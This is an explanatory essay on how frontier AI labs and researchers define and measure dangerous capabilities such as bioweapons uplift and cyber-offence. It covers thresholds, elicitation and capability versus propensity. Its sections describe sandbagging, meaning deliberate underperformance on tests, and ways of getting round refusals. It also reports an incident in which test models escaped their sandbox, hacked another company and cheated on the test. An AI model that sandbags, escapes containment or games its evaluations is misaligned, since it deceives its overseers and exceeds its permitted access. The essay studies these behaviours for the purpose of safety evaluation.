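# How dangerous AI capabilities are defined before they are measured

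## What has to be defined before a model can be tested for danger

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. The usual example is helping someone make a biological weapon, and others include breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. AI developers and governments test new models for these capabilities, and the results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what protections. Before anyone can write a test question, someone has to decide what counts as the capability, how much of it is too much, and what to compare the model's contribution with.

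### The basic terms

Most of this testing concerns frontier models, meaning roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines the frontier "loosely" as models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing models, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. A footnote adds that working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls.

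A capability evaluation is one or more tests meant to show whether a model has a given capability and to what degree. Some evaluations are benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a common definition of a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, which together represent a task or a set of abilities. In practice, a benchmark is usually a fixed list of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Other evaluations need people, either experts who probe the model or volunteers who attempt a task with and without it. Scores depend partly on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model to show what it can do.

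Even the scope of "capability evaluation" varies. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies that measure how an AI system's assistance affects human subjects in real-world settings. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, includes trials in which novices work with a model's help. Such trials need a baseline, which is the tools and knowledge an actor is assumed to have without the model. Uplift is how much the model improves the actor's chance of success over that baseline.

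Testers decide what to look for by using a threat model, which describes a path to harm, including who does what, by what means, and with what result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers first pick a broad area of risk and then work with specialists to write more detailed scenarios. If the specialists think a lack of laboratory skill stops most would-be attackers, the testers build a test of how well the AI model helps with laboratory work.

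A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do if a model has them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have one. The central part is usually the capability thresholds, the levels at which the framework calls for stronger precautions.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to inform decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run, whether to release a model, and whether to tighten security around it. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a case in which test results prompted action. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, but its ability to assist cyberattacks had risen enough for Google to begin a response plan, with more frequent testing and faster work on protections.

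Precautions also have downsides, including for ordinary users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. The company continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

### From a research paper to company policy and law

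The phrase "dangerous capabilities" owes much of its currency to the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, which appeared in May 2023 with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They separated two things an evaluator might look for: whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and whether it has the propensity to. For the capability side they listed nine entries:

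- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test
- self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to escape its environment and sustain copies of itself

The list was a starting point. The paper called it non-exhaustive and gave examples of what each entry "could include". It deliberately omitted abilities such as understanding text, which an attacker would certainly need but which are useful for nearly everything. For "extreme" harm, it suggested a scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. It also offered a rule of thumb for how much capability is too much, though testers could not apply it as it stood.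 Under this rule, a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own.

Companies took up the idea within months. Anthropic issued the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, that version matched levels of capability to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. In December 2023, Google's *Gemini* (2023) report included a section headed "Dangerous capabilities", which cited Shevlane and colleagues and defined the phrase as capabilities that could enable large-scale harm. Google's testers covered four areas: offensive cybersecurity, persuasion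 and deception, self-proliferation, and situational awareness. In the cybersecurity tests, the models solved entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with longer ones. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a fuller account of this line of testing in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for later laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, each with its own wording.

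By July 2026 Anthropic was on the ninth version of its policy. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has four rows: non-novel chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It has no row for cyber-offence or for persuasion, which was on the 2023 list and among Google's first tests.

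### Four levels between a word and a score

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things whose meaning people dispute, such as democracy and ideology. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, gave political scientists a four-level scheme for separating disputes about meaning from disputes about measurement. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted it to generative AI.

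1. The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a term.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, chosen from that spread.
3. The measurement instrument is whatever testers build to fit the definition: questions, guidelines for markers, scoring rules, a procedure for adding scores up.
4. The measurements are the numbers or categories that testers get when they apply the instrument.

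The second level, the systematised concept, requires more than a dictionary definition. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. A researcher must choose the groups, then find observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and then say how to combine the signs, for instance by counting and adding them. The researcher decides later who will do the counting and with what instructions.

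The scheme separates two kinds of complaint about a score. Suppose a critic thinks that a country scores too high on an index of democracy. The researchers may have miscounted, or they may have counted correctly under a definition that covers only elections and ignores an army with a veto over the elected government. A recount would correct a miscount but wouldn't settle a dispute over the definition. Wallach and colleagues call the dispute over the definition a conceptual debate and the one over the counting an operational debate. They want the two kept separate partly so that policymakers and users can take part, since they can argue about a written definition, whereas few people outside machine learning understand the measurement instruments.

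In a later reflection on this work, Adcock still holds that researchers should justify a definition by their goals and context, and should stop calling rival definitions true or false. Political scientists can accept this because two scholars can define democracy differently and both publish. It is harder to accept in safety policy, where a company or regulator ties costly precautions to one definition and other people bear the consequences.

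Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. In one of their examples, two benchmarks are both described as tests of mathematical reasoning, but the makers of one started from "problem-solving abilities" and the makers of the other from AI's possible contributions to mathematical research, so the scores refer to different things under the same name. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition or none, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what their makers intended. The review covered language-model benchmarks in general, so the proportions may not hold for tests of dangerous capabilities.

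### One threshold, worked through

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons is a useful example because it is short and protections already in use depend on it. It covers AI systems "with the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background. For models at this level, the company plans to maintain protections including classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, and security controls.

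The background concept is everything people have in mind when they worry about AI and such weapons. It includes a chatbot that recites textbook chemistry and an AI tutor that works out why an experiment failed, whether the user is a lone poisoner or a state laboratory. Anthropic's sentence excludes nuclear weapons and small-scale poisonings. Well-resourced teams working on new agents fall under a separate threshold.

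The remaining sentence is still some way from a fully systematised concept, because it isn't connected to anything a tester could observe. Before it can be, someone has to decide what nearly every word in it means.

| Anthropic's wording | What a tester has to decide |
|---|---|
| "ability" | Whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off, and how much effort to put into elicitation |
| "significantly" | How big a difference is enough, and whether to measure it in success rates, time, cost or quality |
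| "help" | Whether explaining published knowledge counts, and what the person could have managed with a search engine or an older model |
| "individuals or groups" | How many people, with how much money and time |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | Which degree, since graduates in biology and in computer science both qualify but have very different laboratory experience |
| "create/obtain" | Whether help with buying or stealing a weapon counts as much as help with making one |
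| "and deploy" | Whether a model that helps only with production falls short of the threshold |
| "chemical and/or biological weapons" | Which agents to include, and whether one is enough |
| "serious potential" | How likely the catastrophe has to be |
| "catastrophic damages" | How many deaths, or what other losses |

For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic sets the harm at the level of COVID-19 or worse and gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline. The row for non-novel weapons includes neither detail. A tester who applied COVID-19's death toll to that row would set the harm at least a hundred times higher than one who used the tens of thousands of deaths in the 2023 paper.

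One team might complete the definition by saying that a model crosses the threshold if science graduates without laboratory experience who have the model and the internet complete a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks at least twice as often as similar graduates who have only the internet. A second team might say that a model crosses the threshold if it answers practical laboratory questions as well as a working specialist does. Both definitions fit Anthropic's sentence.

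The two teams will need different tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment. In a relative capability assessment, testers compare a new model's scores, such as those on biology benchmarks, with the scores of an earlier model that the developer judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment, which is closer to what the second team wants, looks for a particular skill whose absence, in experts' view, holds attackers back. The first team needs something like a threat simulation, in which novices attempt a harmless version of a core sequence of steps with and without the model. Studies with human participants take longer than automated benchmarks, which are quick to run but often give an incomplete picture, and can provide stronger evidence about what would happen outside the test.

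The measurements come last. Suppose the first team recruits forty graduates and gives half of them the model. Six of the twenty with the model finish the tasks, compared with three of the twenty without it. The success rate has doubled from 15% to 30%, so the model has crossed the team's threshold. The increase is also 15 percentage points, which a reader might consider large or small. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce the difference, so it is not statistically significant. Adding participants would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't establish whether doubling is the right rule.

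Such a result also can't fully support the claim set out in the precautions. In the same row of the table, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Whether that is true depends on how many people try, what else stops them and how well the safeguards hold, and testing the forty graduates can't measure any of these. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty, writing that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

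Much of the outcome therefore depends on the second level, so it matters who sets it. At Anthropic, a designated Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and that officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Other developers, governments and outside scientists may read the same words differently, and what happens when they disagree is a separate question. In a small example of this problem, Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers pointed out that a phrase about compressing two years of progress into one was unclear. It could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers.

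Wallach and colleagues accept that cost and feasibility at the lower levels often lead researchers to revise a definition they thought was finished. It is much less clear whether test results can also show that one definition is better than another, and so settle such disagreements.

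## What it means for a model to have a capability

Safety frameworks describe what a model "can" do or has the "ability" to do, but a test only records what the model did under particular instructions and limits on time and tools. Cognitive scientists call the observed behaviour performance and the underlying capacity competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs because she does not understand the wording of the question. A language model can fail for similarly incidental reasons, such as the prompt's format. It can also pass without having the capacity, for example if the answers were in its training data.

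A test score is evidence of a capability, and how good that evidence is depends on what a capability is. One detailed account of capability comes from the philosophy of human abilities and relies on the idea of trying. Another treats a capability as a disposition, like fragility.

### Succeeding when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a simple view that they think most machine-learning practitioners hold. On this view, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. These conditions include the prompt and the procedure for choosing words from the model's predictions. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may still have the capability, because it may reliably succeed with a better one.

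Harding and Sharadin object that reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine a man, Kevin, who always separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be shabby. Language models do similar things. BERT, an early model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

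Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a condition. A model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, the outputs best explained as directed at doing X reliably succeed at X across the test questions. They describe an output directed at X as the model "trying" to do X, with quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions.

They also propose a behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "What is 23 + 34?" becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user had told the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be 57 after the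 numbers changed, so the original answer wouldn't count as an attempt at addition. An attempt can be wrong, so the tester checks separately whether the answer is correct.

An evaluator following this account runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and calculates the success rate of the rest. If the model succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions, it has the capability. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

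They give no figure for "reliably", but they do show why the definition needs the word. Without it, a program that picks every word at random would count as capable of almost everything, because it has some tiny chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a working computer virus.

### Capabilities as dispositions

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that capabilities are dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. The glass is fragile even when nothing touches it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Similarly, saying that a model is good at mathematics is a claim about what it would do if someone gave it problems of various kinds, including problems that nobody ever will. Dispositions come in degrees, and they have a causal basis. When the glass breaks, properties of both the glass and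 the blow cause the break.

The formula they use for measuring a disposition is p(v | π, θ).

- v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct final answer to an arithmetic problem.
- π (pi) stands for the features of the situation that affect the behaviour. For arithmetic these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying.
- θ (theta) stands for the properties of the system that combine with the situation to produce the behaviour. Testers can't observe them directly, so they hold them fixed by testing the same system throughout.
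- p is a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The whole expression is the probability of the behaviour, given that situation and that system.

To measure a capability, a tester varies π and records how p changes. The result is a curve, or a surface if several features vary at once. The tester has to choose the features and put them on a scale before running the model. Otherwise "hard" might mean only "whatever this model gets wrong", and the measurement would be circular.

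The same formula covers propensities, which concern how readily a model does something rather than whether it can. Voudouris and colleagues separate the two by what varies in π. A capability is a disposition that varies with the demands of a task, whereas a propensity varies with incentives, such as how well a user justifies a harmful request, how urgent the user's need seems, or whether someone seems to be monitoring the conversation. For example, a chemistry problem gets harder when a step is added, but not when the user gives a sympathetic reason for wanting the answer.

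Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the curves also differ in shape. For capabilities they use a standard formula from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is a single number for the model's level of ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. That chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it. A propensity is different because a model can have too much or too little of it. In one example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious model takes the $10, a reckless one gambles on the $500, and only a model in between picks the $30 gamble, which has the highest average.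 The researchers therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a hill-shaped curve with an "ideal band" in the middle. If the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, the formula becomes the one for capabilities.

One study used instructions to push the propensities of models from six language model families up or down. Propensities estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either alone. These results support treating the two as distinct, but the propensities were mild, including a preference for red over blue, and the questions were deliberately easy so that lack of ability wouldn't affect the answers.

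### Two models with the same average

Suppose testers sort hacking exercises into four levels of difficulty, with equal numbers at each level, and give them to two models.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (hardest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 55% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 55% |

A safety framework calls for stronger precautions once a model succeeds on 30% of the hardest exercises. Model B has crossed that threshold and model A has not, but anyone who saw only the averages would treat them alike.

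The average also depends on the mixture of exercises. If levels 1 and 2 each supplied 40% of them and levels 3 and 4 each supplied 10%, model A would score 82% and model B 61%. With the proportions reversed, A would score 28% and B 49%, so the ranking flips although neither model has changed. This is one of the main reasons Voudouris and colleagues give for denying that benchmark averages measure dispositions. Their example is a model that scores 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. Even if the problems were a fair sample, the score would only predict results on more problems drawn in the same proportions, not how the model handles longer or more abstract problems.

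They have other objections to benchmarks. It is often unclear which system a benchmark score describes, because the score reflects the model's instructions, filters and tools as well as the model itself. Prompt wording and answer format can also change the score when the capability is the same, which is a problem of construct validity. Finally, a benchmark needs questions that people can answer and safely ask, so it doesn't work where a model exceeds human ability or where the task itself is dangerous.

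A more sophisticated statistic doesn't necessarily help. The educational-testing formula above gives each model one ability number and implies that a model with a higher number does at least as well on every question. It can't describe both model A and model B, because A does better on the easy levels and B on the hard ones. Voudouris and colleagues add that researchers usually estimate difficulty from the failures of the models they happen to include. Adding a stronger model can then shift every other model's measured ability.

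Someone has to decide which success rate matters, because the curve doesn't determine it. If a tester summarises each curve by the hardest level at which the model succeeds at least 90% of the time, model A reaches level 2 and model B doesn't reach level 1. If the cut-off is 30%, A still reaches level 2, but B reaches level 4.

Model B's 40% is also ambiguous. B might solve 40% of the hardest exercises every time and the rest never, or it might have a 40% chance on every exercise at every attempt. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these possibilities by reporting a floor and a ceiling alongside the pass rate. In its worked example, a model that solves nine out of ten tasks at least once in four attempts, but no task all four times, has a ceiling of 90 and a floor of 0. The difference is large for an attacker who can try again. Five independent attempts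 would raise a 40% chance on each exercise to about 92%, whereas a model that always fails the same 60% of exercises would stay at 40%.

### Refusal and deliberate failure

Suppose model A scored zero on the hardest level because it refused every exercise. Companies train models to refuse some requests, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between outputs guide further training. Harding and Sharadin think this training mostly changes how often a model tries a task and doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries. They point out that a little further training can undo the refusals and that suitable prompts can get around them. On their account, the refusing model usually keeps the capability, so a tester should discard refusals instead of counting them as failures. If model B attempted only half of the hardest exercises and solved 40%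 of the total, it succeeded on 80% of those it tried.

If training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, there would be no attempts to count. Harding and Sharadin accept that this case is a problem. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that training has removed the ability. They mention a possible repair from the philosophy of human action, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would result in X if it tried that action. For a text-only model, they suggest measuring availability by how likely the model is to produce the relevant text. This repair makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, which blurs the distinction between capability and propensity that the account was meant to protect.

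A content filter is easier to deal with because it sits outside the model. Harding and Sharadin say that if a perfect filter blocks every harmful output, the model keeps its general ability and lacks it only in that deployment. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered model to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is as fragile as before, but the glass and box together are a different object with different dispositions. Someone who stole the model without the filter would have a model whose harmful outputs were no longer blocked.

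If a model refuses dangerous tasks, Voudouris and colleagues propose testing it on harmless tasks with the same demands and extrapolating from the results. Another approach would be to look inside the model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a view on which a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, whether or not that circuit is active. Refusals wouldn't matter on this view, but the tester would have to find the circuit.

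Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect than refusal because it looks like an honest failure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as the "ability and propensity" to respond to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a sandbagged answer is not an attempt, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the model lacks the capability. But their behavioural test could mistake it for an attempt. A model that always gave the correct sum plus one would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording did, so it would pass both parts of the test and appear to be trying and failing. A tester might notice such a simple pattern, but not a model that copied a weaker model's mistakes. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone can't always show what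 an output is directed at and that testers may have to examine the model's internal workings.

On the dispositional account, sandbagging is a propensity that interferes with measuring a capability. A tester could check for it by keeping the exercises equally hard and varying the signs that the model is being tested. If the model's success rate rises when the signs disappear, the difference comes from incentives. If the model recognises every version as a test, its success rate will stay low throughout. The two responses OpenAI lists are to find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

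### Tools, further training and repeated attempts

Elicitation, the practical work of getting the best out of a model, also affects what the claim "the model can do X" means. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success under *some* set of conditions. One successful prompt can therefore establish a capability, but no number of failures can rule it out, because an untried prompt might have worked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects this asymmetry. The company treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

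Testers need some limit on the conditions they try. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for elicitation that matches the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. With that limit, testers ask what the model can do under conditions those people could arrange, rather than under any conditions. Harding and Sharadin allow such narrower claims. For a chatbot on a website, they would vary the prompt, which users control, and hold fixed everything only the company can change.

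A model may fail a set of exercises alone but solve them once it has a code editor and a web browser. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and treat most of what surrounds it as background conditions. By that definition, the model already had the capability before it was given the tools. They also say that a model with complex enough surrounding software can reasonably be called a new model, and that where to draw the boundary is largely a matter of convention. Voudouris and colleagues say that a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model without them, and that testers must state which system they measured. OpenAI specifies a "tool-augmented model" in one of its cybersecurity thresholds.

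Further training raises the same difficulty. Because it changes the parameters, Harding and Sharadin count the result as a different model. But they take success after a small amount of training as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and they suggest using the computing power needed to measure how hard the ability was to elicit. They don't say how much training would be too much. The EU code lists further training, known as fine-tuning, among its examples of elicitation, and a sample safety framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes training models to use tools. Under those rules, a success after training counts as a finding about the original model.

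A model that succeeds at a task once in a thousand tries isn't reliable in any ordinary sense. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cut-offs. Below the lower one, which is near zero, a task is effectively impossible for a model, and above the higher one, the model can do it reliably. A rate of one in a thousand could fall between them, depending on where researchers set them. Harding and Sharadin say in a footnote that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single case may be a concern. On the dispositional account, 0.001 is the value of p for that task, and there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model has the capability until someone sets a threshold.

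How much such a rate matters depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. If the attempts are independent, 3,000 of them give about a 95% chance of at least one success. An attacker looking for a software flaw can often check each attempt automatically, so 3,000 may be feasible, but they would not be if each took weeks of laboratory work. A test of a hundred attempts would probably miss the capability, since about nine in ten such tests would produce no successes.

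### Teams of models, and people with models

Several models working together may succeed where each one fails alone. One might search a program for weaknesses, another write code to exploit them, and a third check the results. By Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, an elaborate enough arrangement of this kind is a new model, with capabilities of its own. The team could also count as trying to break into a computer even if no member does, because the best explanation of the combined output may be that it was directed at the break-in, while each member's output was directed only at a smaller task.

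The dispositional account applies more easily to teams, because θ can describe any system the tester specifies, including a group. But testers can't infer what a team can do from its members' curves, or vice versa. A developer that tests models only one at a time can therefore miss a capability that appears when users combine them.

Many thresholds, such as Anthropic's for non-novel weapons, concern what a person can do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin leave this question aside, saying that it needs separate treatment. Voudouris and colleagues argue that when people attempt a task with a model's help in a trial, the result depends even more on the participants than on the AI system. The味 size of the team, its motivation and its knowledge of ways around the safeguards all affect the outcome. This is a fair reason not to treat such a result as a property of the model. The objection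 is weaker if the threshold describes a person and a model together, since the trial then measures what the threshold is about, provided that the participants resemble the people it concerns.

### The missing theory of difficulty

The dispositional account requires testers to know which features of a task make it hard for a model, and nobody has a general theory of that. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) states that there is no theory of capabilities yet, and that researchers can't tell in advance which tasks larger models will be able to do and which require a change in the model's internal structure. In the example of models A and B, someone sorted the exercises into four levels. If they sorted by what human hackers find difficult, the levels might have little to do with what is difficult for a language model, and the curves would be as arbitrary as the averages.

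Voudouris and colleagues accept that the theory is missing and call finding it the "central scientific challenge" of their approach. Researchers should propose features, test whether they predict success, and revise the list, much as the makers of early thermometers worked with mistaken theories of heat. Some of this work has begun. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text. It compares a model's success on a task when it gets no help with the earlier steps, the correct results of those steps, or false ones. If the model stops failing when it gets the correct results, the difficulty lay in the earlier steps. For propensities, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues to more traits, using test items rated from −3 to +3.

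*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. This takes less theory than a definition that also requires a cause for the pattern, but someone still has to decide which items are similar, and a pattern found in one group gives little reason to expect the same in another.

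Other researchers dispute this approach. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that a valid test must distinguish a system with the right internal mechanism from one that reaches the same outputs by another route. Voudouris and colleagues think that a tester can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism, as one can measure the force that breaks a glass without understanding its molecules. For safety, Voudouris and colleagues seem to have the better case when the outputs are themselves the danger, since working instructions for a weapon are harmful however the model arrived at them. The mechanism matters more when testers want to predict what will happen on tasks they haven't run. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as a capability depends on the measuring operations and scales that people choose. If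 so, two tests that disagree may both be right because they measure different things.

Calling the missing theory a research programme is a reasonable defence of the definition, but it is less helpful to a company that must decide this month whether a model has crossed a threshold. The defence is also weakest for the most dangerous tasks. Voudouris and colleagues compare extrapolating from harmless tasks to the way engineers estimate the strength of a material without loading it until it fails. Engineers can rely on such estimates because others have broken many samples of the same material. Testers can't ask a model to design a working virus to check their prediction, so they have to assume that the features that predict success on harmless tasks also predict it on dangerous ones.

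## What makes a capability dangerous

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, who uses it, what else those people have, and how well others can stop them. Even if testers could measure exactly how well a model plans a laboratory procedure or finds flaws in software, they wouldn't know from that alone whether it was dangerous.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

The argument for this view has two premises. One is that harm needs an actor, means and a setting. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidance from the US standards agency, says misuse risk is "not a function of the model alone" but also depends on attackers' motives, resources and constraints, on the applications that companies build around the model, and on society's defences. Serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with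 only some of them. Someone who wants to release a pathogen needs materials, equipment and a way to spread it, and a chatbot's answers provide none of these.

The other premise is that the same skill can greatly change one actor's odds of causing harm while hardly changing another's. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a nuclear example. A model may explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who will still have no centrifuges or uranium. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what it needs, so advice on arranging its centrifuges could make a real difference.

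If both premises are true, a test of the model alone can't show that it is dangerous, because the score would be the same whoever was going to use the model. Such a test can still help rule out danger, because a model that fails every relevant task despite good elicitation probably won't help any attacker much. NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests that might show a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying.

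How dangerous a capability is therefore depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. A model that can exploit a flaw in a popular program becomes less dangerous when people install the fix, even though the model hasn't changed, just as a key can no longer open a front door once the owner changes the lock.

### Models that need no attacker

A critic can reply that a model able to carry out every step itself doesn't need an actor. OpenAI's higher threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, called Critical, includes models that complete the work "without human intervention". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given "the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

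An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 gives the objection a real example. According to Musheno, models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI's staff had set the test but hadn't intended the models to attack another company.

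The objection shows that harm does not need a human attacker. The models were the attackers, and a definition that covered only help given to people would miss such a case. But the models still needed computers to run on, a route to the internet and a target with a weakness. OpenAI acknowledges the same point for Astra in its condition about tools and access.

The means a model lacks matter more in some fields than in others. For a computer attack, the model may lack only a rented computer and an internet connection, so a test on a realistic network can come close to measuring danger. In biology, the missing means include materials, DNA synthesis and laboratory work, and even a model that could direct all the work would still need access to a laboratory. If there is no human attacker, testers also need to know the model's propensities, especially whether it would start causing harm without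 being asked.

### Constraints on the path to harm

Musheno proposes a definition that takes the actor and the setting into account. A capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It is *significantly* dangerous when weakening that constraint lets more people cause the harm, or makes it substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

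Musheno explains the definition with a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there, such as money, staff, equipment and expertise. Most actors already have some rungs, and a model can add others.

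For example, researchers in 2026 used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design thousands of possible genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 produced working viruses. Musheno counts this as a new rung on the ladder, but the work also took expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and much laboratory screening. A novice with the same models would lack most of these other requirements, which a well-equipped laboratory might already have.

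On this account, an evaluator has to report much more than a score. Musheno's list covers:

- the harm, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and what that actor already has
- the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human work and physical limits that remain
- whether the same capability could also help defenders

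The definition has a gap, apart from the vagueness of "materially" and "credible". A model can weaken one constraint on an attacker without making harm more likely, because another constraint still stops them. An example is someone who has a good explanation of enrichment but no uranium. The definition's wording might count the model's skill as dangerous in this case, but the picture of ladders and gates does not, since the gate is still out of reach. The picture seems the better guide, but it treats feasibility as yes or no, while evidence about attackers usually comes as a change in their chances of success.

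### Choosing a baseline

An assessor needs a baseline to judge how much a model changes those chances. NIST limits its guidance to marginal risk, the additional or novel risk of misuse that a model introduces. The assessor considers the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models, and estimates what the new model adds. If a search engine provides the same instructions just as easily, the model adds little, however alarming the instructions look. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency put more emphasis on marginal risk in its second draft, which followed comments from more than 70 experts.

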